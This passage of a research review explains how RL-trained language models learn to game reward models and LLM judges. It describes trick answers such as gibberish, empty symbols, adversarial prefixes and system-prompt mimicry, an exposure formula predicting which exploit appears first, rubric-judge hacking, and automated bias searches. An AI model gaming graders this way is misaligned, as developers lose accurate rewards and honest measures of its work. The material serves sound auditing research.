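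Cycles can arise even if each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices gives all three answers the same score, which hides the disagreement.

The graph test for shaping rewards also works here, with the score r as the potential. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer A to B, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal r(A) − r(B), so the log-odds around any cycle must add up to zero. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C equally often, each comparison contributes about 1, and they should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. If they instead choose C over A 60 per cent of the time, the cycle adds up to about 2.4 and no scores fit. The test can also catch inconsistent rates when the majority preferences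 don't form a cycle, such as when people choose A over C only 55 per cent of the time.

The auditor has to allow for cycles that appear by chance. If three answers are equally good and one person judges each pair at random, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Repeated judgements of each pair make the test more reliable. If the data contain only two answers to each question, no cycle can appear within a question, so the data pass without having been tested.

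A trained model gives each answer a single number, so it always ranks answers consistently, and an agent can't exploit a cycle in the preference data as a loop. Such a cycle shows where the scores don't represent what people chose. A scorer trained on consistent data can still give every filler step 0.2, and an agent rewarded with the sum of the step scores can then collect 0.2 repeatedly by adding filler steps.

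## Language-model judges: predicting which flaw will be exploited

A reward model receives only a question and an answer. When developers know the right answer, they can also give it to a language-model judge, which checks whether the agent's answer matches it. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 if not.

Simple programs can also compare answers, but they reject some correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that common programs reject about 14 per cent of correct answers to maths problems, often because the answer has an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". When a small language model rechecked the rejected answers during training, the agent's average score on maths benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for an agent trained with the program alone.

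Huang and colleagues wrote 13 classes of trick answers, such as empty symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct, and measured how often each language-model judge accepted them. The acceptance rates didn't predict what happened in training. One agent was trained against the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and another against a version of it that the researchers had trained further as a grader. The agent trained against the original model never exploited it, although the model accepted 20.8 per cent of the gibberish answers. The further-trained judge was more accurate and accepted only 10.6 per cent of the gibberish. Yet after about 450 steps, the agent trained against it was submitting gibberish and single symbols, and the agent's reward rose sharply while its true accuracy fell.

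### How often a trick earns reward

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin start from the fact that training can reinforce a trick only if the agent produces it and the judge accepts it. For each pattern, or class of trick answers, they multiply the two rates to get its exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR.

N is the number of answers per training step. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern, the share of problems on which it accepts such an answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded answers that follow the pattern per step when training begins.

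Each training step in their experiments has 32 problems with 8 answers each, so N is 256. In one run, the two most important patterns were adversarial prefixes, which present the answer as authoritative, and answer explanations, which say the answer is correct without showing any working.

| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefixes | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
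| Answer explanations | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The judge accepts answer explanations more readily than adversarial prefixes, but the policy produces explanations so rarely that the prefixes have more than twice the exposure. The agent exploited the prefixes first.

### Planting the tricks

The policy was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it almost never produced tricks by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers followed any of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied (Huang and colleagues' 13 and one more). Before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues therefore briefly trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by trick answers. They trained three versions of the model, and each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one version, 1.2 per cent for another and 4.0 per cent for the third. The model's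 initial propensity to use a pattern therefore didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Four judges graded six runs each, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. Three other judges, held out to test whether the results carried over, graded three runs each on hard problems. The last three runs used the most vulnerable judge and a model without planted tricks, and the agents exploited nothing. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the agent on 100 problems. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of accepted wrong answers of that class had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

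Agents exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the runs. The table compares three ways of ranking the patterns before training.

| Ranking by | Runs in which the top pattern was the first exploited | Chance that an exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges, where guessing would give 0.5. FPR alone does well there because it rules out the many patterns a judge rarely accepts, but it is much worse at picking out the first pattern an agent will exploit. In 5 of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity. Ranking the judges from least to most accurate gave 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

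The 12 runs are not independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. Six later runs, described below, each started from a different policy. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure for all nine starting policies, the highest propensity for four, and the highest FPR for two.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. For the patterns that took hold, exploitation began at about step 281/x^1.03, where x is the exposure, so the starting step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. That would be expected if exploitation began after a fixed number of rewarded tricks, but the actual number varied from 234 to 804.

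Lyu and colleagues also trained the same starting policies against both of Huang and colleagues' judges. The further-trained judge accepted empty symbols on 63 per cent of problems, and the original on 13 per cent. On hard problems, agents exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs, but exploited the original in only one, the only run where the original's highest exposure passed 1.92. This plausibly explains the earlier puzzle, but nobody measured the propensities of the policy that Huang and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues themselves suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

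### Why hard problems are riskier

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, no pattern took hold, even with an exposure of 9.4.

The reason lies in GRPO, which the researchers used for training. The score that it gives an answer relative to its group is called the answer's advantage. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is s = √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is then

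(1 − q)/s = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

(The earlier example with eight answers used a slightly different standard deviation, which makes the values about 7 per cent larger.)

Suppose a group contains seven ordinary answers and one accepted trick. On a hard problem, one ordinary answer is right, so q = 2/8 and the trick's advantage is 1.62. On an easy problem, five are right, so q = 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. In the first ten steps of the experiments, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of answers to easy ones. At these rates, an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

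A rejected trick has the advantage −q/s, which is a larger penalty when q is high. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, its average advantage is

f(1 − q)/s − (1 − f)q/s = (f − q)/s.

A pattern thus gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's answers in general. With f = 0.7, the average advantage is 1.17 when q is 0.2 but only 0.10 when q is 0.65. With f = 0.5, the pattern gains when q is 0.2 and loses when q is 0.65.

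Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gives a score that also ranks the first exploited pattern highest in all 12 runs. It raises the 0.974 in the table to 0.993, mainly because it gives lower scores to patterns on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues report this score as a secondary analysis and caution that their hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

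The arithmetic applies to any grader used with GRPO, so screening out tasks that a model always solves, as Du and colleagues did, leaves the tasks where a trick gains more if the grader accepts it.

### Predictions recorded before training

Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance. In six of these runs, the planted examples covered only two patterns and made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the data, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. The further runs also introduced two more patterns: reasoning openers, which begin a solution and then stop, and system-prompt mimicry, which imitates an official instruction.

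| Planted patterns, with exposures | Predicted step | First exploited | Later takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefixes (3.33), answer explanations (1.35) | 82 | Prefixes, step 60 | None |
| The same pair (3.37, 0.89) | 81 | Prefixes, step 50 | Explanations, step 70 |
| Empty symbols (4.33), reasoning openers (1.46) | 62 | Symbols, step 40 | Openers, step 50 |
| The same pair (4.55, 1.24) | 59 | Symbols, step 40 | Openers, step 170 |
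| Answer explanations (3.23), system-prompt mimicry (1.43) | 84 | Explanations, step 60 | None |
| The same pair (3.66, 1.55) | 74 | Explanations, step 50 | None |

The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in every run. FPR alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and propensity alone would have done so in the last two. Exploitation always began earlier than predicted, but within the 90 per cent range the researchers had recorded.

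In each later takeover, the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. Exposure doesn't predict these takeovers, but the formula (f − q)/s explains them. Once adversarial prefixes fill most of a group, q approaches 61 per cent, the rate at which the judge accepts them, so they stop gaining. The judge accepts answer explanations 90 per cent of the time, so they still gain if the agent produces any. In the first run, the agent had stopped producing them, so the prefixes stayed.

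The other four runs repeated main runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, as if the developer had repaired that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of them, while FPR alone predicted it in none. In the fourth, exposure wrongly predicted system-prompt mimicry. The judge accepted that pattern on 30 per cent of problems, but it accepted 26 per cent of the policy's answers in general, so the policy had almost nothing to gain from the pattern.

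In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the agent still exploited the same pattern first as it had before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the agent had exploited first, and another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. A developer who repairs one flaw therefore has to measure the others again.

### An audit of the judge and the policy

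A static check of a judge needs only the judge and a list of tricks. Exposure also depends on the starting policy and the training problems, so the auditor must measure it again if either changes. The measurement is still made before training, like the leakiness audit of test suites. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5 per cent of the number that one training run generates.

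If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its exposure is at most 0.19 with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is reassuring for a run of 300 steps but less so for a longer one. If the timing formula held that far outside the data, a pattern with an exposure of 0.19 would take hold after about 1,560 steps.

The auditor must also know which patterns to look for. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that nobody planted. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards each, and in one of the 16 runs the judge's scores rose sharply around step 400. On 150 questions at the end of that run, the judge, GPT-4o, accepted 31.3 per cent of the agent's answers, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. The agent had learned to use headings, bullet points and invented background sections, which isn't one of the 14 patterns. This exploit and the one that Huang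 and colleagues saw both began after step 300, where Lyu and colleagues ended their runs.

A simple test before training could have exposed this flaw. When Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from models that hadn't learned the trick, without changing the content, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) uses the same idea to detect gaming, changing format and content separately to see which one affects the score. On 1,200 language-model examples labelled by people, the method caught 78.6 per cent of the gaming, and 74.2 per cent of the cases it flagged were gaming. The auditor still has to choose suitable changes for each type of task.

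### Judges that score by rubric

Many questions have no single right answer. For these, a developer can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have a judge decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models checked the results.

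At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly accepted and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

Before training, they had also tested both judges on the starting model's answers. On medical questions, the weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3 per cent of its decisions, and the strong judge did so in 4.8 per cent. On science questions, the figures were 19.8 and 5.5 per cent. Like exposure, these error rates combine how often flawed answers occur with how often the judge accepts them, but they cover all flaws together and don't require a list of flaws. The error rates ranked the two judges correctly, but two judges are too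 few for a strong test.

Weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a compound requirement, credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted text that was merely on topic. Mahmoud and colleagues identified these kinds of mistake after training by having a language model analyse 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The proportions hardly changed during training, so a sample from the starting model might have revealed them. Unlike in most of the runs of Lyu and colleagues, no single trick became dominant, perhaps because each question has its own criteria.

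A better judge doesn't fix a flawed rubric. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. The new answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. Exposure wouldn't reveal this flaw, because the judge can apply every criterion correctly, but an auditor could find it before training by adding up the weights.

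In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the judge instead of the policy. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Agents exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. The bonus was the same for every feature, so its size can't explain the differences in whether and when agents exploited it.

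Agents started exploiting a feature sooner when it was more closely associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise in good answers were only about half those in other answers, and agents took 478 and 460 steps to start exploiting the self-praise bonus on the two datasets. They took 68 and 116 steps for two features with nearly equal odds in good and other answers.

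The group comparison may explain this result too. Training reinforces an answer only if its total reward beats the group's average, so a feature that tends to appear in poor answers starts at a disadvantage. An auditor could estimate this disadvantage by comparing the total rewards of the starting policy's answers with and without the feature.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that rubric hacking begins late in training, so a short trial run may not reveal it. To counter this, the paper proposes leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, which makes simple templates less reliable.

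### Looking for flaws without a list

With a list of tricks, finding one that a grader accepts can be quick. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, which tests graders that are ordinary programs, a search through a fixed set of templates found an accepted trick within two tries in 94 of 100 maths trials. Finding new classes of trick is harder. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate this search for reward models:

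1. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share.
2. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. The search favours features that raise the reward model's score but that a stronger judge considers harmful.
4. A language model proposes variations on these features, and the search repeats from the second step.

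The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, and confirmed 10 of 17 candidate flaws on new data. One was a preference for extra spaces between words. The search started from a typo in a sampled answer, then moved to spelling errors, which the model penalised, and later to extra spacing, which it rewarded.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for flaws in language-model judges. It adds known biases to wrong answers, asks the judge to explain its mistakes, and has a stronger model look for new biases in the explanations. Starting from seven biases, it found between 14 and 48 for each judge. In one family of models, the number fell from 48 to 19 as size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. However, any bias that raised the judge's error rate at all counted as real, so some may be noise. *RewardExplainer* (2026) needed only 50 scored pairs of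 answers to suggest six flaws in a reward model, including preferences for padding and prestigious language.

These searches could supply the list of flaws needed to measure exposure, but not how often a particular policy would produce each one. The auditor would still have to sample the policy, and would need many samples for rare flaws.

The research group EleutherAI tried a shortcut for estimating how often rare exploits occur in coding tasks. The researchers began the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit and counted how often one followed. They then weighted the results by how likely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, this method estimated 3 exploits per billion answers, while direct sampling gave about 3 per 10,000. Most early exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, so the method missed them.

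The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but the test was easy. It mainly required distinguishing a model fine-tuned on exploits from models trained on other data, and none of the models were trained with reinforcement learning.
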